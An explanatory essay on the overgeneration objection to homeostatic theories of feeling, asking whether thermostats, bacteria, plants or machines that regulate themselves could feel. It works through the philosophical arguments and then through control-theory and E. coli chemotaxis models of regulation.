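# The overgeneration objection to homeostatic theories of feeling: cells, plants, immune systems and thermostats

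## Homeostasis, affect and the theories that connect them

Homeostatic theories of feeling, found in neuroscience and philosophy, hold that feelings such as hunger, pain and relief originate in an organism's regulation of its own internal state. The neuroscientists Antonio and Hanna Damasio, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have developed versions of this view, and the philosophers and biologists of the enactive school hold a closely related one. The standard objection to all of them is that bacteria, plants, immune systems and thermostats also regulate themselves, yet few people believe that a thermostat feels anything. A theory that attributes a property to things that seem to lack it is said to overgenerate. Whether the objection is fair depends on what regulation is and what the theorists think follows from it.

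### Homeostasis

Homeostasis keeps an internal variable within a range by correcting deviations from it. The idea goes back to the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who from the 1850s described the blood and other body fluids as an internal environment (*milieu intérieur*) that shields the tissues from outside conditions. By 1878 he had concluded that the constancy of this environment makes a free and independent life possible. He credited only birds and mammals with such a life (Bechtel and Bich 2024, *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*). Plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates had what he called an oscillating life, which rises and falls with the conditions around them.

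The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926, using the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" to allow for variation within limits. He too was writing about what he called highly developed living beings, but present usage is much wider. *Exploring the Concept of Homeostasis and Considering its Implications for Economics* (Damasio and Damasio, 2015) gives the standard meaning as an ability present in all living organisms. This wider usage adds bacteria and plants to the list of awkward cases. Returning to Bernard's classification would not remove them, because a bacterium corrects internal deviations however we classify it.

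The human body, for example, normally keeps its core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5 °C (Cannon's figures were 36.3 and 37.3). Nerve endings in the skin and internal organs detect temperature and send signals to the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, which combines them with signals from its own temperature-sensitive cells. If the core is too warm, blood vessels in the skin widen and the sweat glands produce sweat. If it is too cold, the vessels narrow, brown fat burns fuel for heat and the muscles shiver. The review *Thermoregulatory Dysfunction in Parkinson's Disease* adds a voluntary route through the cortex, which leads a person to move into the shade or change clothes.

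Engineers have a general description for loops like this. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, lists four parts: the variable, a sensor that monitors it, a comparator that checks the reading against a desired value (the *set point*), and effectors that act to reduce the difference. This is *negative feedback*, because the response opposes the deviation, and the household thermostat is the usual example. Bechtel and Bich trace this way of explaining homeostasis to the cyberneticists, the circle around the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1943, Wiener and two colleagues proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback.

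A thermostat usually has an identifiable component that holds the set point and can be adjusted, but physiologists have looked for a counterpart in the body's temperature system and have not found one. Romanovsky, a physiologist whose work Bechtel and Bich discuss, argues that several independent loops, each with its own effector, jointly settle at a certain temperature, which he prefers to call a "balance point". Others keep "set point" as a metaphor, meaning that the body behaves *as if* it had one. So it is safest to understand a set point as the value or range to which a regulator returns a variable, without assuming that anything inside the regulator stores it.

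### Allostasis and interoception

Bodies anticipate deviations as well as correcting them afterwards. Cortisol rises before a person wakes, blood pressure rises before exertion, and the sight or smell of food can trigger the release of insulin before any sugar has reached the blood. *Stratodynamics*, the source of these examples, credits Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer with grouping them in 1988 under the term *allostasis*, which means regulation that acts before an expected deviation or shifts the target value. Fever shifts the target. A feverish patient at 37 °C shivers and reaches for another blanket because the body is now working to maintain a higher temperature.

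Physiologists disagree about whether the term "allostasis" was needed. In their 2015 paper, Damasio and Damasio treat allostasis as essentially homeostasis with ranges in place of fixed points. This leaves out Sterling's emphasis on prediction, the use of past information to adjust the body before demand arrives. A system can keep a variable within a wide range without predicting anything. Bechtel and Bich make a better case for keeping only the older term, arguing that Cannon's original concept of homeostasis was broad enough to include anticipation.

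An animal that regulates itself with a nervous system needs signals from inside its body. *Interoception* is the nervous system's sensing of the body's internal state. Much of it never reaches awareness, so it is not the same as bodily feeling, although some researchers use "interoceptive awareness" interchangeably with "interoception". *Interoception as a Mechanism Linking Anxiety, Cardiovascular Disease, and their Co-Occurrence* gives blood acidity as an example of a signal that operates outside consciousness, and cardiac sensations as an example of one that people can notice. Bacteria and plants have no nervous system, so they do not have interoception in this sense, although they do sense some of their own internal conditions.

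### Good for the system, and good to feel

Discussions of homeostasis and feeling often conflate four things: detecting a state, responding to it, whether the state is good or bad for the system, and whether it feels good or bad. All four are present when a woman's core temperature climbs towards 42 °C. Her thermoreceptors detect the rise, and her body responds by flushing and sweating. The heat is bad for her because, by Cannon's account, certain proteins in nerve cells coagulate at 42 to 43 °C. It also feels bad to her, as she is hot, heavy and desperate for shade.

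Detection, response, benefit or harm, and feeling can all occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can also occur separately. A glass thermometer detects heat but does not respond to it. Coagulating protein harms a nerve cell even if no receptor registers the temperature, so a state can be bad for a system that fails to detect it. When blood sugar rises after a meal, the pancreas detects the rise and secretes insulin to lower it, which benefits the person, who feels none of this. Conversely, something can feel very good without benefiting the organism, as cocaine does. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) uses cocaine as an example of something that people and animals seek out although it meets no nutritional need.

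*Affect* is feeling that is good or bad to some degree, such as hunger, pain or relief. *Valence* is the felt goodness or badness of a state, as distinct from its being useful or harmful. *Sentience* is the capacity to have feelings with valence. In all these definitions, feeling is conscious. Solms and colleagues borrow the philosopher Thomas Nagel's formula that an organism has conscious states if there is something it is like to be that organism. Biologists sometimes speak of the "valence" of a chemical for a bacterium, meaning only that the cell swims towards it or away from it. Using the word that way in a debate about feeling would settle by definition whether the bacterium feels anything.

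A machine can represent some situations as better than others while having nothing of its own at risk. A chess program, for example, scores positions but is not harmed by losing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, distinguishes such representations from self-maintenance and existential precariousness, and notes that theorists disagree about which of them bears on consciousness.

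The hard step for a homeostatic theory is getting from *bad for the organism* to *feels bad to the organism*. Solms and colleagues start by observing that a shortage of oxygen in a burning building is bad for the animal trapped inside but not for the universe. Because this badness exists only from some organism's point of view, they call it subjective in "a rather limited sense". Bleach is bad for a bacterium in the same relative way, and nobody would take that alone as proof that the bacterium feels anything. A homeostatic theory therefore needs a further reason to infer felt badness from relative badness, and theorists supply different ones.

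### Four accounts of what feeling is

Antonio and Hanna Damasio hold that the basic feelings are *homeostatic feelings*, which include hunger, thirst, pain, malaise, well-being, and quieter ones such as the feeling of one's own breathing. Damasio and Damasio (2024) call these the "inaugural" events of consciousness in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*. Sensing and responding are much older and more widespread than feeling, and the Damasios think they can occur without it. Through feelings, an organism learns that it exists, whether it is faring well or badly, and that it may need to act. In *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, Singer and Damasio (2025) link homeostatic feelings to significant departures from physiological balance in either direction, so they include satiety as well as hunger. They treat fear and excitement as patterned combinations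 of such departures.

Solms thinks of a feeling as a felt need. According to Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, moving away from a homeostatic settling point feels unpleasant and moving back towards it feels pleasant. Breathing, for example, is normally controlled by a reflex suited to the kind of air the species evolved in, but that reflex fails in the smoke of a burning building. Animals without feeling could then do little better than act at random, and most would die. An animal that feels its suffocation ease or worsen as it moves can change course in time. For Solms, feeling exists to let an animal choose what to do in circumstances that instinct does not cover, and learn from the results.

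Seth starts from the fact that the brain has no direct access to the heart or the gut, only to the signals they cause. He writes in Nautilus that it therefore has to infer the state of the body by best guessing, much as it infers the objects in front of the eyes. On his account, emotions and moods are how a person experiences these guesses, which serve primarily to control the body and only secondarily to represent it accurately. A person perceives being cold, for example, in order to stay warm. *“Being You. A New Science of Consciousness” by Anil Seth*, a review of his book, finds this hard to follow once Seth extends it to every emotion and mood. That is a reasonable worry about regret, which has no obvious connection with blood sugar. It has much less force against simple bodily feelings such as hunger and thirst, which are the overgeneration objection's main concern.

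The biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson did much to shape enactivism, drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas. It begins with *autopoiesis*, a system's continuous production of its own parts and boundary. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson, 2013) illustrates the idea by contrasting a bacterium, which can produce another bacterium by itself, with a virus, which needs a host cell to produce another virus. An organism has to keep producing itself, and it can fail. Enactivists hold that this gives it a point of view from which things around it are good or bad for its continuation, and they call responding to things as good or bad in this way *sense-making*. On this view, life is already a kind of concern for itself, and feeling is that concern as the organism lives it. Feeling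 is therefore part of the organism's effort to go on existing, rather than something evolution added later to do a separate job. Enactivists disagree about whether the sense-making of a single cell involves feeling.

The Damasios, Solms and Seth all give feeling a function, which raises the question of whether an unfelt process could perform it equally well. When something blocks a person's airway, for example, the violent effort to get air is entirely automatic. Damasio and Damasio's 2015 paper calls the accompanying air hunger a "bonus", because it guarantees attention to the danger but the reflex would happen without it. Their case for feeling therefore has to rest on what follows the reflex, when the person must decide what to do and remember it for next time. Solms's case also rests on this later stage. He concedes that an unfelt process performing the same function is conceivable, but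 replies that vertebrates nevertheless perform it by feeling, just as most of them walk on legs although other ways of getting about are possible.

### Damasio against the thermostat

It is a little unfair to raise the thermostat as an objection to Antonio Damasio as though he had overlooked it. In *Why Your Biology Runs on Feelings*, an extract from his 2018 book *The Strange Order of Things*, he argues that the traditional concept of homeostasis, with its automatic corrections, is too narrow for humans and many other creatures with complex nervous systems. He says these creatures have automatic controls, such as insulin, but also a supplementary mechanism that works through mental experiences that express a value.

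Damasio objects that the thermostat picture leaves out feeling, whereas Bechtel and Bich object that it leaves out ranges, anticipation and the many overlapping mechanisms that act on a single variable. An engineer could build all three into a heating system and still have no reason to think it felt the cold. Damasio thinks feeling makes a difference to behaviour, because felt regulation is more adaptable than the automatic kind and also goes wrong more often. The Damasios argued in 2015 that hunger guides the search for food better than an unfelt fall in blood sugar would, but that fat and sugar are so pleasant that people eat too much of them, and some develop diabetes as a result.

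## The objection as an argument, and what an answer must do

The overgeneration objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything that regulates itself has affect.
2. Bacteria, plants, immune systems and thermostats regulate themselves.
3. At least one of these has no affect.
4. Therefore, it is false that anything that regulates itself has affect.

The argument is valid, because a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. Someone with no opinion about bacteria or plants can make the objection with the thermostat alone. A defender of premise 1 must show that every item on the list either feels something or does not really regulate itself. The thermostat may not regulate itself, since it controls the temperature of a room. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, thinks the problem arises for any theory grounded in causation, persistence, feedback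 or self-maintenance, and adds corporations and databases to the list.

### Who accepts which premise

Hardly anyone asserts premise 1 explicitly. *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents* (2021), a paper on building artificial agents around homeostasis, comes close. It says that a change in a homeostatic variable has positive or negative valence depending on whether it benefits or harms the organism, and that these valences "lead to affects and feelings". The paper attributes the underlying reward system to living organisms generally, just after describing bacteria swimming towards food, so the claim seems to cover bacteria too.

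The Damasios reject premise 1, since they think organisms sensed and responded long before any of them felt. Solms also rejects it. He and his colleagues hold that an organism feels only the needs it currently prioritizes, which are the ones it is uncertain how to meet, and regulates the rest in a stereotyped way without feeling them. But they also set a much weaker requirement when they write that an agent may be said to feel when something merely pushes it away from its preferred state and it must infer its condition under uncertainty. Many simple regulators work from unreliable signals, so how far Solms's view is from premise 1 depends on what he counts as inference.

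Other theorists deny premise 3, at least for living things. *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (Thompson 2022) describes several. The biologist Lynn Margulis and her co-author Dorion Sagan wrote that every autopoietic cell is conscious. Arthur Reber and František Baluška hold that all living things, and only living things, are sentient, because they think even a bacterium could not behave flexibly without feeling. All of these theorists can still say that a thermostat feels nothing, because on their views feeling comes with life, not with regulation as such. They then need to explain why life should make the difference. Thompson himself finds a gap between responding to what is good or bad for oneself and feeling it as good or bad, but he also thinks the case for limiting feeling to animals is inconclusive.

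### Sufficiency, necessity and function

Premise 1 is the claim that self-regulation is *sufficient* for affect. This is easy to confuse with the claim that self-regulation is *necessary* for affect, or that regulating the body is the *function* of affect. For example, the function of a heart is to pump blood, but pumping blood is not sufficient for being a heart, since a bypass machine also does it. Nor is it necessary, since a heart that has stopped is still a heart.

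An unfeeling bacterium refutes the sufficiency claim but not the other two. To refute the necessity claim, a critic would need something that feels without regulating itself. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that a disembodied silicon brain might be conscious, although it would arguably not be alive. If such a brain could suffer without regulating itself, the necessity claim would be false, regardless of whether bacteria feel.

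Another objection to the function claim is that feeling does nothing useful for an organism. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad writes in *Explaining Feeling* that he has yet to hear an adaptive explanation of feeling. In his view, the useful things for an organism are what it does and its capacity to do it, and he sees no causal account of how feeling adds to either. This is a serious challenge to the function claim, but it is separate from the overgeneration objection.

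Some writers infer too much from the function claim. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* argues that consciousness is an adaptation for dealing with the problems of living, and that this blocks the inference that consciousness is even possible in most, though not all, non-living things. The argument does remove one reason to expect consciousness in a thermostat, which has no such problems. But it cannot show that the thermostat lacks consciousness, because a trait that is an adaptation in living things can also occur in machines, as wings do in aircraft.

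### When homeostasis does no work

A homeostatic theorist can therefore avoid the objection, as stated, by dropping the claim that regulation is sufficient for feeling, but this creates a new difficulty. If regulation is not enough, some further feature, X, must distinguish a person who feels hungry from a pancreas that releases insulin. Later sections examine the main candidates for X, which include neural mapping (in which a nervous system builds patterns that correspond to states of the body), the ranking of several needs, and prediction. The theorist must also say whether a system with X but no body to regulate would feel.

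Suppose X produces feeling with or without homeostasis. If X were prediction, for example, a weather-forecasting computer that predicted in the right way would feel something, even though the weather makes no difference to it. A functionalist, who thinks that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, may accept this. On that view, regulating a body is part of how feeling arose on Earth, but other things could feel without doing it. Anyone who holds the necessity claim has to reject this, because the computer would be a counterexample. Someone who holds only the function claim can accept it, but their theory then explains why feeling evolved and no longer helps to decide what feels. To find out whether a machine feels, one would look for X and ignore regulation.

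If instead the system without a body does not feel, the theorist must explain why X needs regulation to produce feeling. One decent answer is that X makes a state conscious, and regulation makes it good or bad for someone. The forecasting computer might then have experiences of some kind but no affect, since nothing would be at stake for it. Homeostasis would then explain the valence that affect has by definition. But a chess program with X has a goal and can fail to reach it, so a theorist who denies that losing could feel bad to it must still explain why only bodily stakes count.

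*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to answer the objection without assuming the conclusion. According to the paper, AI systems have values in the sense that they prefer some reactions to others, but they do not experience valence, because they lack an inherent drive and the situations they respond to do not affect them. This follows readily from the paper's definition of having feelings as experiencing situations as affecting one's own life, but anyone who doubts that feeling requires a life of one's own will also doubt that definition.

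If X does need regulation, a chatbot with X would have no affect, but a robot that had to keep itself charged and intact might. Solms and colleagues quote Seth as accepting that embodied robots could need energy and structural integrity, and that these needs would amount to real but non-biological homeostasis. Their own agent, a program whose "body" is a set of simulated variables, is less like an organism than such a robot. For this agent, surviving means keeping those variables within bounds, which they also count as non-biological homeostasis. The theorist's reason for requiring a body should settle whether this is the kind of regulation X needs or only a description of it.

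### The thermostat before the homeostatic theories

Much of the objection's force comes from the conviction that thermostats feel nothing. Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about the minds of thermostats decades ago, though they began with beliefs rather than feelings. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considered a thermostat that turns the heating off when the room is a degree too warm, turns it on when the room is a degree too cold, and otherwise leaves it alone. He credited it with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not credit it with beliefs about its own beliefs or about unrelated matters, such as who won the battle of Waterloo.

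John McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Nobody needs to talk about a thermostat this way, and he admitted that he insisted on the example "partly as a provocation". But he found it useful at home. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, not a mistake by either thermostat.

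None of this implies that the thermostat has feelings. McCarthy deliberately ascribed mental qualities one at a time, so that he could ascribe a belief to a machine without ascribing the rest of a mind. His own standard also counts against ascribing feelings to the thermostat. Saying that a person is unbearably hot describes how the heat feels to that person, and we know of no corresponding information that the same words would express about a thermostat.

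The philosopher John Searle thought it absurd to ascribe even beliefs to thermostats. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) asserted "without argument" that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, that the study of the mind starts from such facts, and that a theory that denies them is false. If "beliefs" is replaced with "feelings", this becomes the overgeneration objection, with premise 3 as a starting point that needs no support. Searle was a little unfair to McCarthy in suggesting that telephones and light switches would have beliefs too, because McCarthy had restricted the claim to machines that solve problems, and his criteria favour ascribing as few beliefs as will account for a thing's behaviour.

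Searle also offered something closer to an argument. He wrote that we wanted to know what distinguishes the mind from thermostats and livers, and that a theory that gives minds to all of them cannot explain the difference. That would make the theory disappointing, but not false. Nobody rejects Newton's theory because it gives every body a gravitational pull.

Chalmers did not assume that a thermostat feels nothing. He moved down a scale of complexity, from dogs and mice through fish and slugs to simple neural networks, and asked where experience should "wink out". Any stopping place seemed arbitrary to him. A thermostat has three information states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action, so he suggested that it might have three equally simple experiences. We might compare them to seeing only black, white or grey, although he thought even that comparison too rich. He presented this as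 one reasonable possibility and said explicitly that he had not demonstrated it.

Chalmers replied that anyone who calls the idea of a conscious thermostat crazy must explain what the thermostat lacks, and he found the usual suggestions unconvincing. He saw no reason why it should matter in principle that a thermostat is not alive. He thought that a brain, like a thermostat, could in principle be built without putting any consciousness in. He also expected that once we understand brains, we will be able to explain how they work without mentioning consciousness, as we already can with thermostats.

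Homeostatic theorists should take little comfort from this. Chalmers treats the thermostat as a candidate for experience because it processes information, as a compact-disc player and a car engine also do, and not because it regulates anything. If he is right, homeostasis plays no part in explaining experience. His argument also does not refute premise 3, which is about affect. He suggests that a thermostat might have something like a featureless flash of experience, but gives no reason to think it would be pleasant or unpleasant. One can therefore grant the thermostat all three of its experiences and still deny that any of them is unpleasant.

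### How good is the case for premise 3?

Harnad holds that stones and toasters, and probably microbes and plants, have no feelings, and that this leaves "nothing to explain". For him, the puzzle is why other organisms do feel. This seems to put the burden of proof in the right place. People know that they feel, so any theory has to accommodate that fact, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a bacterium. Thompson adds that if we can explain what a bacterium does without supposing that it feels, then supposing that it feels explains nothing more.

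But this gives only modest support to the claim that bacteria do *not* feel. If, as Chalmers remarks, a complete account of a brain's workings would also have no need to mention feeling, then the lack of need is a poor guide to whether feeling is present. Relying on it would lead us to conclude, wrongly, that we don't feel either.

Appeals to the thermostat often assume the premise without supporting it. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, for example, builds a statistical model for assessing whether a system is capable of consciousness, and tries it on a thermostat to check that its results are sensible. This is a good way to check a model, but the test cannot also count as evidence about thermostats.

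Premise 3 therefore rests on a very firm conviction that thermostats don't feel, a much less firm one about bacteria and plants, and a preference for not adding feelings to an explanation that works without them. This is probably enough for the thermostat, because its makers can list everything it does, nothing on the list resembles what people or animals do when something hurts, and even Chalmers said only that it might have experiences. A theory that implied thermostats feel discomfort would need extraordinary independent support. The premise is open to dispute for bacteria, so the objection is more secure if it doesn't depend on them.

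### Three tests for a restriction

A theorist who agrees that thermostats feel nothing needs a *restriction*, a condition added to self-regulation so that fewer systems count as feeling. Requiring a backbone, for example, would exclude bacteria, plants, immune systems and thermostats, but this restriction is flawed. We can see why by applying three tests, which can be used on any proposed restriction.

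The condition has to give a definite answer about each system on the list, and it should not exclude people, dogs or anything else whose feelings are hardly in doubt. It need not exclude everything on the list. If a bacterium meets the condition, the theorist can accept that bacteria feel, provided they say so openly. Requiring a backbone gives the expected answers for the original list but also excludes octopuses, which is a bad sign.

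**The answer needs a reason that does not come from the cases.** Nobody can say why feeling should need a backbone, except that the requirement gives the desired answers. Requiring complexity is more respectable but has the same weakness. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers compares consciousness with life. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction require it. If consciousness also requires complexity, it must be because complexity makes some further property possible, and the theorist should say what that property is. Without such a reason, we would also be reasoning in a circle, choosing the theory to fit our judgements about cases and then citing it to support those judgements.

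Khadangi's theory shows what taking this seriously can require a theorist to accept. On his theory, a subject is a continuing physical process that must itself inherit the consequences of its own discriminations and cannot pass them on to a replacement. An ordinary thermostat fails this test because an equivalent unit could replace it without interrupting any history that mattered to how it works. A bacterium might pass. Khadangi accepts that it would then have a minimal form of experience, and declines to add a complexity threshold just to exclude it. He concedes that one can imagine a system that meets all his conditions and has no experience, and describes his denial that such a system exists as a conjecture. He says that if the conditions kept turning up in systems that other evidence strongly suggested had no experience, this would count against his claim that they are sufficient for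 it.

**An answer has to apply to organisms and machines alike.** Solms and colleagues expect critics to say that their agent only has a programmed reward signal, which misleading inputs can hijack. They answer that human addiction fits the same description, with evolution as the programmer. Their reply shows that the complaint cannot be used against machines alone, though not that the agent feels anything. Conversely, a theorist who counts a robot's low battery as a need should not demand more from a wilting plant.

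### Four verdicts on machines

A restriction can yield any of four verdicts on whether machines feel. The verdict follows from the restriction itself, and the theorist who proposed it may hope for a different one.

A condition excludes machines *in principle* if no machine could ever meet it. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) supports one such condition, that only living systems can be subjects. It contrasts an organism, which builds its own metabolic boundary from the bottom up, with an AI system, whose training adjusts numbers on existing hardware. Whether this condition excludes every machine depends on how we use the word "machine". If engineers made something that grew and maintained itself as an embryo does, a defender of the condition could call it alive and count it as a subject.

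Machines are *excluded as built* if no existing machine meets the condition but a future one could. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites the lack of an inherent drive against present AI systems. This lack excludes machines only as built, unless there is a further argument that nobody could build one with such a drive. People often mistakenly infer from this that machines are excluded in principle. For example, we can't infer from a language model's lack of metabolism whether an artificial system could have one.

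The verdict is *undecided* if the theory's condition does not determine whether the system qualifies. Suppose a theory requires a system to have needs, and a program keeps three simulated quantities within bounds. Unless the theory specifies whether a simulated need is a need, we cannot tell whether the program meets the requirement, even if we know every line of its code.

Finally, machines are *admitted* if at least one existing machine meets the condition. Solms and colleagues argue for this verdict when they say that agents of the kind they are developing may plausibly be said to feel something. The verdict follows only if their condition is sufficient for feeling. A critic could reply that if a fairly simple program meets the condition, perhaps the program is another counterexample, like the thermostat.

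## How thermostats and bacteria regulate themselves

A thermostat and the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* are useful test cases because engineers and biologists can explain how both work almost part by part. The same equation describes some heating controllers and the bacterium's sensing system. This supports the overgeneration objection, because a theorist who attributes feeling to only one of them cannot use the equation to justify the difference. But the equation describes a signal inside the bacterium, and holding that signal steady is different from keeping the bacterium alive.

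### The on-off thermostat

The simplest thermostat switches a heater or cooler fully on or off. In many older models, the sensor is a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. The bending opens or closes an electrical contact, and turning the dial changes how far the strip must bend to do so. The thermostat can therefore compare the temperature with the set point without a separate part to calculate the difference.

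If the thermostat switched on and off at the same temperature, tiny fluctuations would make it switch constantly. According to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, designers therefore set the turn-on and turn-off temperatures slightly apart, with a range between them called the *dead band*. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) gives figures for an air conditioner with a set point of 20 °C when it is 32 °C outside. Cooling starts when the room reaches 20.75 °C and takes 20 minutes to bring it down to 19.25 °C. The cooling then stops, and the room takes 27 minutes to warm up again.

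When the room is at 20 °C, the air conditioner may be running or idle, depending on whether the room last reached the upper or the lower limit. The switch's position therefore records which of these two past events was more recent, but nothing else about the past.

In *On the Difference between Physics and Biology*, Ellis and Kopel (2019) describe homeostasis in organisms by a rule of the same kind, with a lower and an upper limit. Their examples include blood pressure and the sodium level in nerve fibres, and they allow the limits to vary, for instance between sleeping and running. They acknowledge that a thermostat follows this rule too. They think the two differ in where the rule came from, since people designed the thermostat to follow it and natural selection tuned the organism.

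### Proportional and integral control

On-off control makes the temperature swing up and down. A *proportional* controller avoids this by supplying more heat the further the room is below the set point. A simple model of a room with such a heater is:

dT/dt = −a(T − T_out) + bK(T* − T)

Here T is the room temperature, T_out the outside temperature and T* the set point. The first term is the heat the room loses and the second is the heat it gains. K is the heater's power per degree of error, and b converts power into a rate of warming. Suppose time is in hours, a = 0.1, bK = 0.4, the set point is 20 °C and it is 0 °C outside.

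This room can't stay at 20 °C. At that temperature there is no error, so the heater supplies nothing, while the room loses 2 °C per hour. At 16 °C the room loses 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 °C per hour and the heater adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 °C per hour, so the temperature stops changing. The room settles there, with a lasting error of 4 °C. Setting dT/dt to zero gives the error for any values:

T* − T = a(T* − T_out) / (a + bK)

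A stronger response shrinks the error without removing it. Doubling bK to 0.8 brings the room to 17.8 °C, and raising it to 4 brings the room to 19.5 °C. According to the University of Exeter, a very strong response in real heaters also makes the temperature overshoot and eventually become unstable. Turning the dial up to 25 °C instead would make the room settle at exactly 20 °C, but only while it was 0 °C outside. At −10 °C outside, the same setting would give 18 °C.

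A better solution is to add up the error over time and let the total control some of the heating. Call this running total S:

dS/dt = T* − T

We can add a term cS to the equation for the room, with c = 0.05. S keeps growing as long as the room is below 20 °C, so the heating keeps increasing. The system can come to rest only when the error is zero. If S starts at zero with the room at 16 °C, it rises to 40 degree-hours, which supplies 0.05 × 40 = 2 °C per hour, exactly what the room loses at 20 °C. If the temperature outside then drops to −10 °C, the room cools for a while, S rises to 60 and the room returns to 20 °C.

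Engineers call this *integral control*. It works without an outdoor temperature measurement, as long as the heater is powerful enough to cope with the cold.

### How *E. coli* finds food

*Chemotaxis* is movement towards or away from chemicals. *E. coli* swims by rotating six to eight long filaments called flagella. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight *run*. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell *tumbles*, which leaves it in roughly the same place but pointing in a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives average durations of about one second for a run and a tenth of a second for a tumble. In a thin liquid, a tumble turns the cell by 68° on average.

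The cell tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising. Runs towards the source therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell gradually drifts towards food even though it can't steer.

Receptors in the cell membrane bind the attractant. They form complexes with a protein called CheA, which attaches phosphate groups to a small messenger protein, CheY, when it is active. When CheY carries phosphate, it binds to the flagellar motors and makes the cell tumble. Attractant makes the receptor complexes less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell keeps running.

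With this pathway alone, a cell surrounded by plenty of attractant would hardly ever tumble, even when swimming away from the richest spot, because its receptors would stay inactive. Two more enzymes modify the receptors so that the cell can respond to changes in concentration whatever the overall level. CheR adds methyl groups, which make a receptor more likely to be active, and CheB removes them.

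Methylation changes more slowly than attractant binding, so the number of methyl groups reflects the attractant concentration over the recent past, while the amount of bound attractant reflects the concentration now. Receptor activity depends on the balance between the two. This is why *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) calls methylation a "molecular memory". The term need only mean that a present physical state depends on what happened earlier, as the position of the thermostat's switch does, and not that the cell recalls anything.

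### Why receptor activity returns to the same level

After a sudden rise in attractant, receptor activity drops and then returns to about its earlier level, even though the attractant is still there. Biologists call this return *adaptation*. In earlier models, adaptation depended on the reaction rates having just the right values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, showed that the arrangement of the reactions could produce adaptation without such fine tuning.

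In the simplest version of their model, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate, V_R, and CheB removes them only from active receptors. If m is the amount of methylation and A is receptor activity, then:

dm/dt = V_R − V_B · A / (K_B + A)

V_B is the fastest rate at which CheB can work, and K_B is the activity at which it works at half that rate. Methylation stops changing only when the two terms are equal, which happens at one particular level of activity, A₀ = K_B · V_R / (V_B − V_R). For activities close to A₀, the equation simplifies to:

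dm/dt = k(A₀ − A)

Neither equation contains the concentration of attractant, which affects methylation only through activity. So at any constant concentration, the system can come to rest only when A = A₀.

Suppose, for example, that activity (A) equals methylation (m) minus the effect of the attractant, and that A₀ = 1. (The true relationship is a curve, but the argument is the same.) With no attractant, m = 1 and A = 1. When attractant with an effect of 0.6 arrives, activity falls to 0.4. This is below A₀, so methylation rises until m = 1.6 and activity is back at 1. If the effect had been 0.3, methylation would have stopped at 1.3 and activity would again have returned to 1.

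The equation for methylation has the same form as the equation for S in the heater. In both, a stored quantity changes in proportion to the present error, so it amounts to a running total of past errors. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) proved in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral control, and argued that any system needs some form of it to adapt perfectly and robustly.

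Barkai and Leibler tested how robust their full model was by randomly doubling or halving all its biochemical parameters. More than 80 per cent of the altered versions still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. In 1999 Alon, Surette and colleagues ran a similar test on real bacteria by changing the amounts of chemotaxis proteins in the cells. The cells' resting behaviour and adaptation time varied a great deal, but the precision with which they returned to their resting behaviour did not.

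The resting activity varies because A₀ depends on the amounts of the enzymes rather than on a value stored in the cell. For example, A₀ is 1 when V_R = 1, V_B = 3 and K_B = 2. If the cell makes 50% more CheR, V_R rises to 1.5 and A₀ rises to 2. Activity will still return exactly to its resting level after a disturbance, but that level is now twice as high.

The error is useful to the bacterium, though not to the householder. Suppose a cell swims up a gradient so that the effect of the attractant rises by 0.001 per second, and k is 0.007 per second. Methylation lags behind throughout the climb, so activity stays about 14 per cent below A₀. This deficit suppresses tumbling and keeps the cell on course. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes this as taking the rate of change of the concentration while smoothing out random noise. Dufour, Fu and colleagues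 (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that a swimming cell's own movements keep changing its surroundings, which can hold its sensors away from their resting state.

### Adaptation times and failures in real cells

In *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) timed the process in living bacteria. They attached fluorescent labels to CheY and to the enzyme that removes its phosphate, so that the light from the labels showed how active the pathway was. They then added attractant in a single step and measured how long the pathway took to regain half of its lost activity. This often took less than 200 seconds. It took longer after stronger stimuli, because the receptors needed more methyl groups to offset them.

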